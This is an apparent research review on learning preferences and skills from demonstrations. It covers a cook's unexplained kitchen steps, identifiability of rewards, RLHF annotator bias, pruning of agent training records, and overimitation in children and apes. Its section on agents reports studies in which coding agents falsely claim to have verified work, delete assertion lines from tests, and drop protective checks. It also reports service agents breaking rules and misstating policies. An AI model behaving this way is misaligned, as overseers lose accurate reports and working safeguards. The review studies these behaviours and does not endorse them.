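| She values doing it, at 3 | 0.28 | Close it, if she wants it done for her |
| She believes that closing it prevents a leak, a benefit of 3 | 0.28 | Find out whether she is right |
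| The burner knob is broken and she has no other way to stop the gas | 1 | Close it until someone mends the knob |
| She did it once by chance and it became automatic | 0.27 | Leave it out, if it has no other use |

The ten recordings rule out only one explanation, that the step was a separate accident each evening. The broken knob fits them best, because someone with only one option takes it every time. A learner that wrongly assumes she had a choice will mistake the constraint for a preference.

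Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and irrationality. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

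Three extreme pairs always fit. Applied to the cook, they are:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner simply runs through these motions.
- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants is to perform each of these motions, the double tap included.
- She detests every one of these motions, and her planner always picks whatever she likes least.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out these three pairs, though most people would reject them as silly. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that explains the cook must contain enough information to generate her policy, and each of these three needs only that policy and a few more lines of code, so all three are about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible account of her is longer because it has to specify which biases she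 has and how strong they are. Reversing the signs in that account, so that she wants the opposite of what she seems to want and plans perversely, adds almost nothing to its length.

More recordings would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the cook does in every situation. The result depends on the programming language being a reasonable one, and the claim that sensible accounts are longer is argued for but not proved. Even so, preferring simple models does not solve the problem, and a designer needs something beyond the recordings to rule out the possibility that the cook hates everything she does.

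Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that no realistic model of a person will be exactly right. They also distinguish two uses of reward inference, and a robot that only has to imitate can work with the wrong explanation as long as the resulting behaviour is good. In the cook's own kitchen, a robot that infers she enjoys closing valves is as safe as one that infers she is preventing leaks. The explanation matters once she moves to a flat with piped gas, where the robot has to decide whether to look for another valve.

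### Assumptions and questions that help

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing piece a normative assumption, an assumption about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. The noisy-choice model includes a strong one, that people tend to choose what is good for them. This assumption rules out the perverse cook but accounts poorly for habits. A designer could add that adults rarely endanger their families on purpose, or that what people say about their own reasons is some evidence of what those reasons are. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and their judgements often agree.

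Another option is to learn the link between reward and behaviour from data, as *Supervised Reward Inference* does. This requires cases in which the true reward is known, and it replaces an assumption about the link with the assumption that the cook resembles the people in those cases.

It also helps to know whether she is still learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches a person improve at a task. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can find the best action with the crude rule of assuming that whatever the person did last is best. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee recovering the full reward from such a person. If a new cook eventually settles on closing the valve, the robot may learn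 that closing it is best without learning whether skipping it would delay her by a second or destroy her house. If the learner instead follows the noisy-choice model with increasingly accurate estimates, the observer can infer the rewards from how often she takes each action.

The most direct remedy is for the robot to ask. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who carries a coffee cup past a laptop at varying distances. The distance may not matter to them, or they may have been busy keeping the cup upright. For each concern, the paper's model uses θ for how much the person cares about it and β for how much attention they pay to it. The probability of a demonstration depends on the products β₁θ₁, β₂θ₂ and so on, so the demonstrations can't show whether a product is near zero because the person doesn't care or because they weren't paying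 attention. The robot therefore names the concern it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations in which the person pays attention to it.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, these named requests improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Requests without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and showing people the robot's current behaviour first made it worse by 0.016. The gain is small, and the conditions were favourable because Merker and colleagues told participants all four goals beforehand and the robot always named the right one.

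Separate βs would also limit the harm from the unexplained valve, because the β for the valve could drop to zero while the evidence about the hot pan kept its full weight. But a robot using the method of Merker and colleagues would not ask about the valve, because the method looks for concerns whose values vary widely between demonstrations. The cook performs the rolling-pin tap identically every evening, so it would look carefully optimised, and the robot would take it for a firm preference. A language model also screens out concerns that a typical person would find irrelevant to the task, so a step with an obscure purpose might never reach the list. To handle seemingly useless steps, a robot would need to do almost the opposite and ask about whatever is consistent and unexplained.

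Asking the cook settles some of the cases in the table above. She can say that the knob is broken, or that she likes the routine. She can also say that she believes there is a leak, but she may be wrong. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises the problem this creates, using the example of a person who values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless. Should an AI help him get what he wants, or what he would want if he knew better? If the cook's answers don't settle the matter, changing the situation, for instance by fixing the knob, can help distinguish between explanations that fit everything the learner has watched her do.

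### When the demonstrator saw something the learner cannot

Unlike in the cases so far, the learner often lacks information that the cook has. She may open a window because she smells gas, which a video doesn't record. The learner then sees her open the window on some evenings for no apparent reason.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out when imitation can succeed anyway. Their example uses drone recordings of traffic. The drone captures speeds and positions, *Z*, and the driver's acceleration, *X*, but not the tail light of the car in front, *L*, which the driver watches. In a stripped-down version every quantity is 0 or 1, and ⊕ gives 1 when its two inputs differ:

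*L* = *Z* ⊕ *U*,  *X* = *Z* ⊕ (not *L*),  *Y* = *X* ⊕ *Z* ⊕ *L*

*Z* and *U* are independent coin flips, and *Y* is the quality of the driving. Substituting the driver's rule for *X* gives *Y* = 1 every time, so the driver is perfect. In the recordings, however, *X* looks like a coin flip unrelated to *Z*. A cloned policy therefore chooses *X* by coin flip and scores 0.5 on average. No policy based on *Z* can do better, because success depends on *U*, and *Z* carries no information about *U*.

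Zhang and colleagues' condition, the π-backdoor criterion, uses a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it directly influences. They delete the arrows that leave the action, so any association that remains between the action and the outcome must come from shared causes. Imitation is possible if the learner can observe a set of quantities that accounts for all of this association and includes no consequences of the action. The learner should then take each action as often as the expert did when those quantities had the same values. They proved that if no such set exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee that any policy will match the expert.

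A hidden cause is therefore harmless if it influences only the action. Suppose the cook taps her rolling pin whenever a certain song comes on the radio. The robot can't hear the song, but the song does nothing to the bread, so the robot gets equally good results by tapping at random on the same share of evenings. But suppose she opens the window when she smells gas. The leak causing the smell also endangers the family, so a robot that opened the window at random, as often as she does, would air the kitchen on the wrong evenings. However much video it has watched, the robot needs a gas sensor to know when to open the window.

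Extra observations can make imitation worse. Zhang and colleagues added a car in the left lane to the highway example. The hidden tail light and the weather both affected this car's braking, and the weather also affected the outcome. A policy that ignored the car reproduced the expert's outcomes almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018 between the two distributions, compared with 0.29 for a policy that used everything in the data. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) describe a similar case in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, in which wind disturbs a simulated robot ant's compass. An ordinary imitator learns a link between compass readings and turns that holds only under the training wind, so it walks into walls when the wind changes. Across their simulated tasks, methods that ignored the causal structure almost never succeeded, while the new causal methods reached 90 per cent of the expert's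 success rate on average.

Where the criterion fails, the learner may still be able to use the recorded data to find an observable quantity through which the action has all of its effect on the outcome. If the data also show how each policy would change that quantity, the learner can choose a policy that reproduces the values the expert obtained. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, extend the problem to disturbances that neither the expert nor the imitator can see, and use the earlier history of each recording to correct for them.

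The criterion of Zhang and colleagues takes the diagram as given, which limits its use for steps that appear to do nothing. If the diagram has no arrow from the tap to the bread, keeping the tap and dropping it are equally good. If it has an arrow from the half-hour rest to the bread, the rest matters. Someone has to decide whether to draw each arrow, and the learner doesn't know which ones belong.

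### Preference inference for language models

Developers of language models also use the noisy-choice model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model to predict the annotators' choices, then train the language model to give answers with high predicted reward. The probability that an annotator prefers answer A to B is 1/(1 + exp(−β(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))), which is the same formula with two options.

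Suppose one of two flatbread recipes ends with a reminder to close the gas valve, and three in four annotators prefer the shorter recipe. The best-fitting reward is then higher for the shorter recipe by (log 3)/β, or about 1.1 when β is 1. Changing β changes the size of this gap but not which recipe gets the higher reward. A fixed β can therefore allow for careless annotators, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

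Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested this with questions designed to trigger known reasoning errors. They built training data in which the biased answer won three comparisons out of four. The language model they started from chose the correct answer 42.4 per cent of the time. After training with any fixed β they tried, it was correct less than 2 per cent of the time. They then had another language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the choices it rated as likely to be biased. Accuracy rose to 67.6 per cent. In the recipe example, the preferred answer flips once the β of the mistaken comparisons falls below a third of the β of the others.

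The correction works only where the judging model detects the error. Horter and colleagues found gains of more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β model for biases the judge identified well, and at most 1 point for the four it could barely detect. They also used simulated annotators. The method suits textbook fallacies, on which psychologists agree. With traditional cooking steps, a judge could easily mistake an unfamiliar reason for superstition and give the least weight to the people who know most.

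Other recent work questions whether annotators' answers fit the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the standard model assumes all annotators share the same underlying preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many answers are not real preferences, because people make them up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Random noise should mostly cancel out in a majority vote, so a shift of this size suggests that the inconsistent answers are biased in a particular direction.

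*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that annotators' beliefs about what an AI system can do change which behaviour they prefer, and that wrong beliefs can lead to worse policies. Someone who assumes that a robot can't smell might prefer the video in which it skips the gas check, and the reward model would record a dislike of gas checks. Copied evidence is a problem here too. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes one role of annotators as providing independent evidence about some fact, but ten annotators who all follow the same example in their instructions do not provide independent evidence.

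Reward inference can also replace the plain copying of text. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on written examples with a two-part objective. One part is ordinary behaviour cloning, which predicts the next piece of text. The other ties each choice to the value of the text it leads to. Its weight is adjustable, and at zero only cloning remains. The method matched or improved on cloning in their main tests and produced more varied answers. But it still infers its reward by treating the examples as what an expert would write. If every worked solution in the training set opens by restating the question, the inferred reward will favour doing so, whether or not it helps solve the problem.

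## Which steps are cut when language-model agents learn from recorded work

A language-model agent works in rounds until it gives an answer. In each round it writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a web search or a code runner, and reads the result. Developers often train one agent, the student, on records of a stronger agent's work. This is behaviour cloning, with reasoning and tool calls in place of arm movements.

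Developers usually keep only the records of successful runs. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method for coding agents, which is to discard every run whose final code fails the tests. This removed 61 per cent of one public collection of about 25,000 records.

The successful records still contain a lot of apparent waste, such as failed searches and files opened twice, which makes agents more expensive to run. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, found that an agent's record of fixing one software issue averaged 48,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) over 40 steps. Because the model rereads the record at every step, it processed about a million tokens per issue.

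Pruning the records also changes how the student behaves. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), students trained on curated records took 10.3 per cent fewer steps than students trained on ordinary successful ones, and were 19.5 per cent less likely to reread parts of files they had already seen. Pruning is meant to have this effect, but a student may also lose a useful habit if pruning removes it from the records.

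### Finding the rounds that feed the answer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, started with 6,196 records of an agent using tools to answer questions about images. They had GPT-5.4 turn each record into a graph. The model drew an arrow from an earlier round to a later one only if the earlier round produced a specific fact, name, number or link that the later one used and would have failed without. They instructed the model to leave the arrow out when in doubt.

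A program then deletes every round with no outgoing arrow, except the question and the final answer. Each deletion can leave an earlier round with no outgoing arrow, so the program repeats the process until no such rounds remain. An optional second edit merges parallel rounds, which draw on the same earlier rounds and feed the same later ones. A language model can then rewrite the merged reasoning as a single passage.

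In one record, an agent answers a question about who founded SAGE Publishing and who set up its London office. The agent searched for the founder and found Sara Miller McCune. It searched for the London office and got the same snippet. It then opened the company's history, which dates the office to 1971, and answered. No later step used the result of the second search, so the program cut that search. The results of the two remaining lookups were used only in the answer, so the program could merge them.

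Cutting the second search leaves a misplaced remark in the record. Before opening the company history, the agent begins its reasoning by noting that the previous result added nothing new. Dead-end removal doesn't edit the other rounds, so in the pruned record this remark comes straight after the search that found the founder. The failed search also led the agent to try the company history, but the graph leaves this out. By design, it doesn't record a dependency when a later round merely reacts to an earlier one.

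### What pruning did to accuracy

Chen and colleagues trained the same base model on different versions of the records and tested each student on four sets of questions.

| Training records | Average accuracy | Messages per question |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 48.35% | 23.9 |
| Dead ends removed | 50.04% | 15.9 |
| Dead ends removed, parallel rounds merged and rewritten | 48.10% | 14.3 |
| Rounds deleted when a model judged them redundant | 44.32% | 27.3 |

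Removing dead ends from the records shortened the student's work by a third, but the evidence that it improved accuracy is weaker. The student trained on pruned records gave 19 more correct answers out of 1,101 than the student trained on unpruned records. Chen and colleagues also reported the best of four checkpoints for the first student but tested only one for the second. The first student's other three checkpoints scored between 45.11 and 47.91 per cent, all below the second student's result.

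In the last row of the table, a language model read each record and decided which middle rounds to keep, without using a graph. The student trained on the resulting records scored 44.68 per cent, slightly below the base model before any of this training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the deletion of rounds containing facts still used in the rest of the record, which taught the student to cite things it had never looked up.

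Suppose an agent looks up who directed a film, searches for the director's birthplace, and answers with the name of a town. If the model deletes the first lookup, the student has to predict a search for a name that nothing earlier in the record supplies. Chen and colleagues guarded against deletions that would leave a name in the final answer without a source, but the director's name isn't in the final answer.

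The benchmark scores don't count invented sources, so they can't confirm this explanation. Deletion by a model also changed far more records than dead-end removal did (4,446 compared with 986), so some of the damage may come from the amount of cutting.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *WebClipper*, which prunes the records of web-search agents. Their starting agent scored 41.0 per cent on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions. Further training on records from which a model had deleted rounds lowered the score to 22.0 per cent, while training instead on records pruned with a graph raised it to 42.7 per cent. Training on unpruned records raised it to 46.7 per cent, so graph pruning preserved the agent's original accuracy but lost most of the possible gain. A mixture of pruned records and records with nothing to prune also reached 46.7 per cent, with slightly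 fewer rounds.

### Why a successful record makes a check look useless

Chen and colleagues classify as redundant both failed tool calls and rounds that only verify something. Their instructions for drawing the graph rule out arrows for a round that only confirms a known fact, and their instructions for deletion without a graph list extra re-verification as removable.

If a check confirms a fact that an earlier round already supplied, it has no outgoing arrow in the graph and the program deletes it, but the program keeps a check that finds a mistake because later rounds use the correction.

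Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks and double-checks its main fact every time. The fact is wrong in 20 tasks, the check catches all 20, and every task ends well. Pruning the checks that changed nothing removes 980 and keeps 20. The student sees a check in 2 per cent of the records, and there may be nothing beforehand to show which facts are doubtful. If it checks a random 2 per cent of its own tasks, it will catch fewer than one mistake in 20 on average.

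The success filter hides the problem even before pruning begins. A second agent that never checks would get 980 of the same tasks right and 20 wrong, and the filter would discard the 20 failures. All the remaining records, from both agents, would end in a correct answer, so checking would appear to make no difference to the result.

More careful pruning doesn't solve this. *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* (2026) describes a procedure for agents that read price charts. It tries deleting steps, restores them if any test fails, and replays the shortened record in an empty sandbox before using it for training. This omission test should catch the missing-source problem. But the shortened record only has to reach the right answer from the same chart, so the procedure can still delete a second look that found nothing wrong in the original recording. Developers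 prune written reasoning on similar grounds. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a method that removes reflection it classes as redundant, fine-tunes on what remains, and later adds a penalty for length.

Chen and colleagues' benchmarks measured whether another model judged the final answer correct, and how many messages and tokens the student used. They did not measure how often the student checked its work or whether it could recover from a false search result, and they had no tasks in which a mistake would change something in the world, such as a booking. If a check prevents one wrong answer in 1,000, a student that skips it would get only about one more of the 1,101 questions wrong, which is far too small a difference to notice.

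One of their further experiments gives some reason for concern. They trained the student on unpruned records to prefer the pruned version over the original, which makes the removed steps less likely instead of only leaving them out. The number of messages fell by about half. In all five versions of the experiment, accuracy fell by between 4.1 and 11.1 percentage points on MMSearch, a set of 171 search questions, but rose on a set of very hard knowledge questions. The results don't show whether the student lost useful checks on MMSearch or searched too little.

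A more direct test would give the students false information. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) offers a suitable design for data-analysis agents. Its main setting corrupts the first eligible tool result without the agent knowing, but the agent can still find the truth by running a new check. Matching runs with correct results show the drawbacks of checking when nothing is wrong. Comparing students trained on pruned records with students trained on unpruned ones in both kinds of run would show whether pruning had removed checks that they needed.

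### Masking steps and trimming old results

Slinko and colleagues keep every step in the record and change only which ones the student model learns to produce. They had Claude 4 Sonnet label each step in 5,000 records of failed coding attempts as good, unnecessary or harmful. During training, the student reads the harmful steps but isn't trained to predict them, so it can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. It is still fully trained on the unnecessary steps. Because the method removes no steps, it can't leave a later step citing a fact whose source is missing.

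Slinko and colleagues tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. A student trained on 5,000 successful records solved 30.9 per cent. Adding the 5,000 failed records unchanged lowered this to 28.5 per cent, but adding them with the harmful steps masked raised it to 32.2 per cent. When they also masked the supposedly harmful steps in the successful records, the score fell to 29.4 per cent. They don't explain the drop, but some of those steps may have been useful.

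The labels were unreliable. On 444 steps that people also labelled, they agreed with only a quarter of Claude 4 Sonnet's "unnecessary" labels, and the model found just 22 per cent of the steps they had marked as unnecessary. Slinko and colleagues' method tolerates these errors because it treats unnecessary steps the same as good ones. A method that deleted the steps labelled unnecessary would remove three useful or harmful steps for every unnecessary one. Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025, and newer models may judge better.

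AgentDiet, built by Xiao and colleagues, shortens the record while the agent is working and involves no training. After each step, a cheaper model checks the step from two steps earlier and, if it is long, replaces the unneeded parts with a short note. In one case, the agent had run a project's tests and received a long list of passes and one failure. The cheaper model kept the failure and added a note that most of the other tests had passed, which cut the step from 1,995 tokens to 259.

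Across two agent models and two benchmarks, trimming with AgentDiet lowered the total cost by 21.1 to 35.9 per cent and changed success rates by no more than 2 percentage points. The agent had already run its tests by the time AgentDiet trimmed the output, and it could run them again if needed. Cruder trimming did more harm. In a trial on 100 tasks, deleting the long older steps outright reduced success from 65 to 58 per cent and increased the average number of steps from 39.7 to 45.4, because the agent had to recover lost information.

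Much of what such systems remove is repetition. *TraceLite* (2026) reports that 41.75 per cent of the tool results in a newer agent's records overlapped with another result in the same record. But a repeated result can still be informative. If an agent looks at its changes again after running a test, an identical result shows that the test did not alter the code.

### What agents do with checks and old code

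Some agents skip checks and can still get full marks on benchmarks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline agent that cancelled a reservation and didn't look it up again to confirm the change. The agent received a perfect score because the database ended in the right state. According to the paper, tools can fail silently or return old data, so an agent that skips this step may wrongly assume it has succeeded.

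*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined customer-service tasks that three models from 2025 had completed successfully. In 27 to 78 per cent of these successes, depending on the model and the type of task, the model broke a requirement along the way. Most violations were disallowed actions or false statements about policies and data, and few were skipped checks. A filter that checked only the final result would have passed all of these records on to a student as good examples.

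Coding agents sometimes claim to have checked work when they have not. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found that agents reported their work as verified without a relevant test after their last change to the code in 22 of 510 complete runs of one system and 32 of 510 of another. These counts are rough because the reviewer was an AI assistant that could see the overall results. None of these studies compares agents trained on pruned and unpruned records, so they don't show that pruning caused the behaviour.

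An agent can check its work and still miss mistakes if the check is poor. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code left by the one before. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely reduced the chance of a hidden mistake. After a hidden mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. When the agents received an outside message that a request had failed and had one chance to repair it, the share of chains they completed rose from 51 to 59 per cent. A benchmark that stops after one request would not measure the damage an undetected mistake does to later ones.

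With existing code, models often make the opposite error and keep too much. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' patches with those of human developers. In 29.0 per cent of the patches that passed the tests, the model kept code that the developer had removed, adding a condition or workaround instead. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives. But on 200 tasks where the only correct change was a deletion, the best model still failed about one in five. Even when told exactly which lines to remove, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19.5 per cent of the tasks, often because it deleted too much or added something.

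There is less evidence about models removing safeguards that look redundant. *OmniCode* (2026) includes removing or reversing protective checks among its categories of faulty patch, for example by deleting a check that a user account is active. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents removed 101 assertion lines from existing test files over 504 steps. These lines make a test fail when a condition doesn't hold. The count doesn't show whether any of them still mattered.

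Training can change how readily a model deletes code. Ebrahimi and colleagues added 12,800 examples of deletion to a small model's training data, or 0.7 per cent of the tokens. The model's tendency to leave unwanted code in place fell by 13.9 percentage points, and it also did better on general coding tasks. All the deletion-only test tasks involved code that developers had chosen to remove, so the tests don't measure whether the model also became more likely to delete a safeguard it should have kept.

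## What children, adults and apes do with visibly useless steps

Preschool children often copy a step even when they can see that it does nothing, and adults copy such steps at least as faithfully. Chimpanzees and bonobos mostly leave them out. People are very good at learning from one another, but whether their habit is a reason for a robot to keep every step it sees depends on why people copy and how closely the steps in the experiments resemble those in a kitchen.

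### The puzzle box

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, compared 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda with 16 children, aged three and four, at two Scottish nurseries. Each had to use a rod to get a reward (food for the chimpanzees, a sticker for the children) out of a plastic box. The box had a hole in the top, behind a bolt, and a hole in the front, behind a door. The front hole led into a sloping tube with the reward at the bottom. A barrier just below the top hole stopped the rod from reaching the reward.

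The experimenter tapped the bolt, removed it and pushed the rod into the top hole, where it hit the barrier. She then opened the door, pushed the rod into the front hole and pulled out the reward. Only the actions at the front were necessary, but an observer could not know this when the box was opaque. A second box had the same structure but transparent walls, so the barrier was visible. The tube was black in both boxes, so no one could find the right hole by looking for the reward.

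Each participant watched three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of the next two. They then did the same with the other box. Horner and Whiten calculated the share of each participant's rod insertions that went into the useless top hole. The table gives the medians.

| | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
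| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that began with the opaque box often used the top hole, but nearly stopped once they could see inside. Those that began with the transparent box hardly used the top hole, and mostly kept ignoring it when the box became opaque. They seem to have applied what they had learned about the mechanism to the opaque box. The children used the top hole for most of their insertions in every condition.

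In a pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. In the main study, she therefore told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, then left the room. They still copied her, and they typically put the bolt and the door back before calling her, so they don't seem to have been trying to show her how well they had copied.

Only six chimpanzees were tested in each order. Poking a stick into a hole comes naturally to them, so with the opaque box they may have learned where to poke without copying how. But they still went to the useless hole because someone else had, and stopped when they could see that it was pointless. Two control tests suggest that they understood enough to make that judgement. They usually chose a rake that would touch the food over one that would miss it, and usually avoided a rake when a transparent barrier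 blocked its path to the food.

Later studies have found the same difference between people and apes. Clay and Tennie (2018), in *Is overimitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, showed visibly irrelevant actions to 77 children and 46 bonobos. The children readily copied the actions, but none of the bonobos did. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review that disputes other claims about what only humans can do, accepts that there is still no evidence of apes copying steps they can see are irrelevant.

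Apes and monkeys do learn from demonstrations in other ways. Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues (2025), in *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, tested 39 children and 21 capuchin monkeys. In both species, copying depended on whether an action could plausibly have produced the reward and on the demonstrator's signals. The researchers suggest that only the children may have understood those signals as teaching.

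### What counts as overimitation

Hoehl and colleagues reviewed 54 studies published between 2005 and 2018. They count only the copying on the transparent box as overimitation, because only that box let the observer see that the extra actions were unnecessary.

Their definition also covers only extra actions, not inefficient ways of doing something necessary. In one experiment, infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her head. Copying her is not overimitation, because the press does turn on the lamp. Similarly, a robot that kneads dough by hand despite having a mixer is not overimitating, but one that copies the double tap of the rolling pin is, provided it can tell that the tap does nothing.

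It is hard to check whether an observer can see that a step is useless, because this depends on what the observer already knows about how things work. Hoehl and colleagues ask whether a child who has used a remote control might reasonably think that moving a bolt on the outside of a box affects something inside. An experimenter who uses a transparent box to show that a step is useless assumes the child knows that nothing is passing invisibly through its walls.

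### Age and culture

On the transparent version of Horner and Whiten's box, people copy more of the useless actions as they get older, which is evidence against calling the copying a childish mistake. According to Hoehl and colleagues, 23-month-olds copy almost none of these actions. The rate increases steeply by preschool age, rises slowly between three and six, and is close to the maximum in adults.

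However, Freier and colleagues (2015) found the opposite trend in familiar tasks such as making a sandwich. Five-year-olds copied fewer irrelevant actions than three-year-olds, and both ages almost stopped copying them when they had help with planning. The younger children may have lost track of which action served which purpose. Making flatbread is much more like making a sandwich than like opening a puzzle box, so the high copying rates in puzzle-box studies may exaggerate how often people copy odd steps in a job they understand.

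Most of the evidence comes from Western countries, but researchers have also found overimitation in Bushman communities in southern Africa, among Aboriginal Australians, and in Japan and Vanuatu. Aka children aged four to seven, from hunter-gatherer communities in the Central African Republic, were an exception. They copied almost no useless actions, although Aka adults did copy them. Ngandu children of the same age and region copied many more than the Aka children.

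The age at which children start copying useless steps may depend on how hierarchical their society is and how its members bring up children. Evidence from Vanuatu gives this some support. Children there copied more useless steps than American children did when the demonstrator presented a task as practical, but both groups copied at high rates when the demonstrator presented it as a convention. Parents in Vanuatu were also more likely than American parents to see conformity as a sign of intelligence and good behaviour. So even if all human groups overimitate, what children learn about when to conform seems to affect how much they do it.

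### Copying when nobody seems to be watching

In these experiments, an adult shows a child a strange box, does something pointless to it, and hands it over. The child could easily conclude that the adult wants the pointless step repeated. Hoehl and colleagues think that a playful setting and the wish to do well probably raise the rates of copying in most studies.

Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, avoided this problem by placing a transparent puzzle box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher dressed as a visitor waited until a real visitor was busy at the next game. She then opened the box, performing the useless steps as well, laughed at the note inside, put it back and moved away. A second researcher stood behind a video display and watched what the real visitor did next.

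Of 100 people who saw this and then got the note out themselves, 84 performed all or part of the useless sequence, compared with 18 of 121 people who had not seen anyone use the box. Children and adults did not differ significantly. Of the 84, 78 removed the bolt by the method they had seen, although pushing and pulling it worked equally well. Everyone said afterwards that they had not realised they were in an experiment.

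Visitors were not randomly assigned to the two groups, because some started on the box before the researcher could demonstrate it and ended up in the comparison group. The researchers who scored people's actions also knew who had seen the demonstration. Neither problem is likely to explain the difference between 15 and 84 per cent. But the result depends on the setting, because people on a day out lose nothing by spending a few extra seconds on a game, and moving the parts of a puzzle box is part of the fun.

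### When copying has a cost

Children sometimes keep copying useless steps even when they are under some pressure to be quick. Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues (2011), in *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture*, had children race an orangutan puppet to a reward. The children kept the useless steps and repeatedly lost. Hoehl and colleagues point out that the children may have been trying to play fair. If they thought everyone was supposed to open the box that way, they would have seen the puppet as cheating.

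In *Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition*, Flynn and Smith (2012) found that adults copied irrelevant actions even under time pressure and with money at stake. Fewer than half did so when they believed the demonstrator was just another participant. That is hard to reconcile with the zoo study, in which most people copied a demonstrator who seemed to be just another visitor. The results may differ because the two studies measured different things. Hoehl and colleagues count Flynn and Smith among the researchers who use "overimitation" more loosely, for copying actions that participants could not tell were irrelevant. People who can't tell whether a step matters have good reason to consider who is demonstrating it.

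Children are less likely to copy a useless step when it would harm someone. *The Rationality of (Over)imitation* (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018) describes an experiment in which the unnecessary action destroyed a valuable object belonging to another person. Children performed the action much less often than when it was harmless, and they were less critical of others who left it out. They still performed it more often if the experimenter had introduced the activity as a convention. A robot trained by behaviour cloning does not take such harm into account when it copies a step.

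### Copying out of a mistaken belief about causes

In *The hidden structure of overimitation* (2007), Lyons, Young and Keil proposed that children copy a useless step because they have come to believe that it works. Children grow up surrounded by devices whose workings they can't see, and watching adults is a good way to learn about them. Lyons and colleagues argued that when an adult deliberately acts on an unfamiliar object, a child automatically stores every action as part of how the object works, a process called automatic causal encoding. If this is right, children should keep copying even when they have been told to stop and are trying to.

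The experimenter first trained children aged three to five to notice useless actions. For example, he tapped a jar with a feather, unscrewed the lid, took out a toy dinosaur, and asked which of these actions were necessary. He praised children who said that the feather was unnecessary. Then he retrieved a toy turtle from an unfamiliar, largely transparent object, again including a useless action. He told the child to get the turtle out in any way they liked, and left the room.

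The children copied the useless action far more often than other children used the same part of the object without a demonstration. Those who had done best in the training copied as much as the rest. Two follow-ups tried to get rid of the effect:

- After saying that the study was over, the experimenter asked each child for help. He was in a hurry and needed to know whether his assistant had put the turtles back for the next participant. The child was alone and had every reason to look quickly. On two of the three objects, copying did not fall significantly. On the third it fell, but it was still four times as common as it was without a demonstration.
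- The experimenter warned a new group of 29 children that he might do something "silly and extra", and told them to do only what they had to. This did not significantly reduce copying either. With only about 15 children for each object, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

Neither result rules out a strong social habit. A better case for mistaken beliefs comes from a further experiment using an object in two halves, with the useless action performed on one half and the turtle inside the other. Many children copied the action when a connector joined the halves, but far fewer did when the halves stood apart, and that lower rate was not significantly higher than among children who had seen no demonstration. The gap matters because even young infants are surprised when one thing seems to move another without touching it. Children who only wanted to join in a copying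 game should have copied in both cases, since the adult did the same thing each time.

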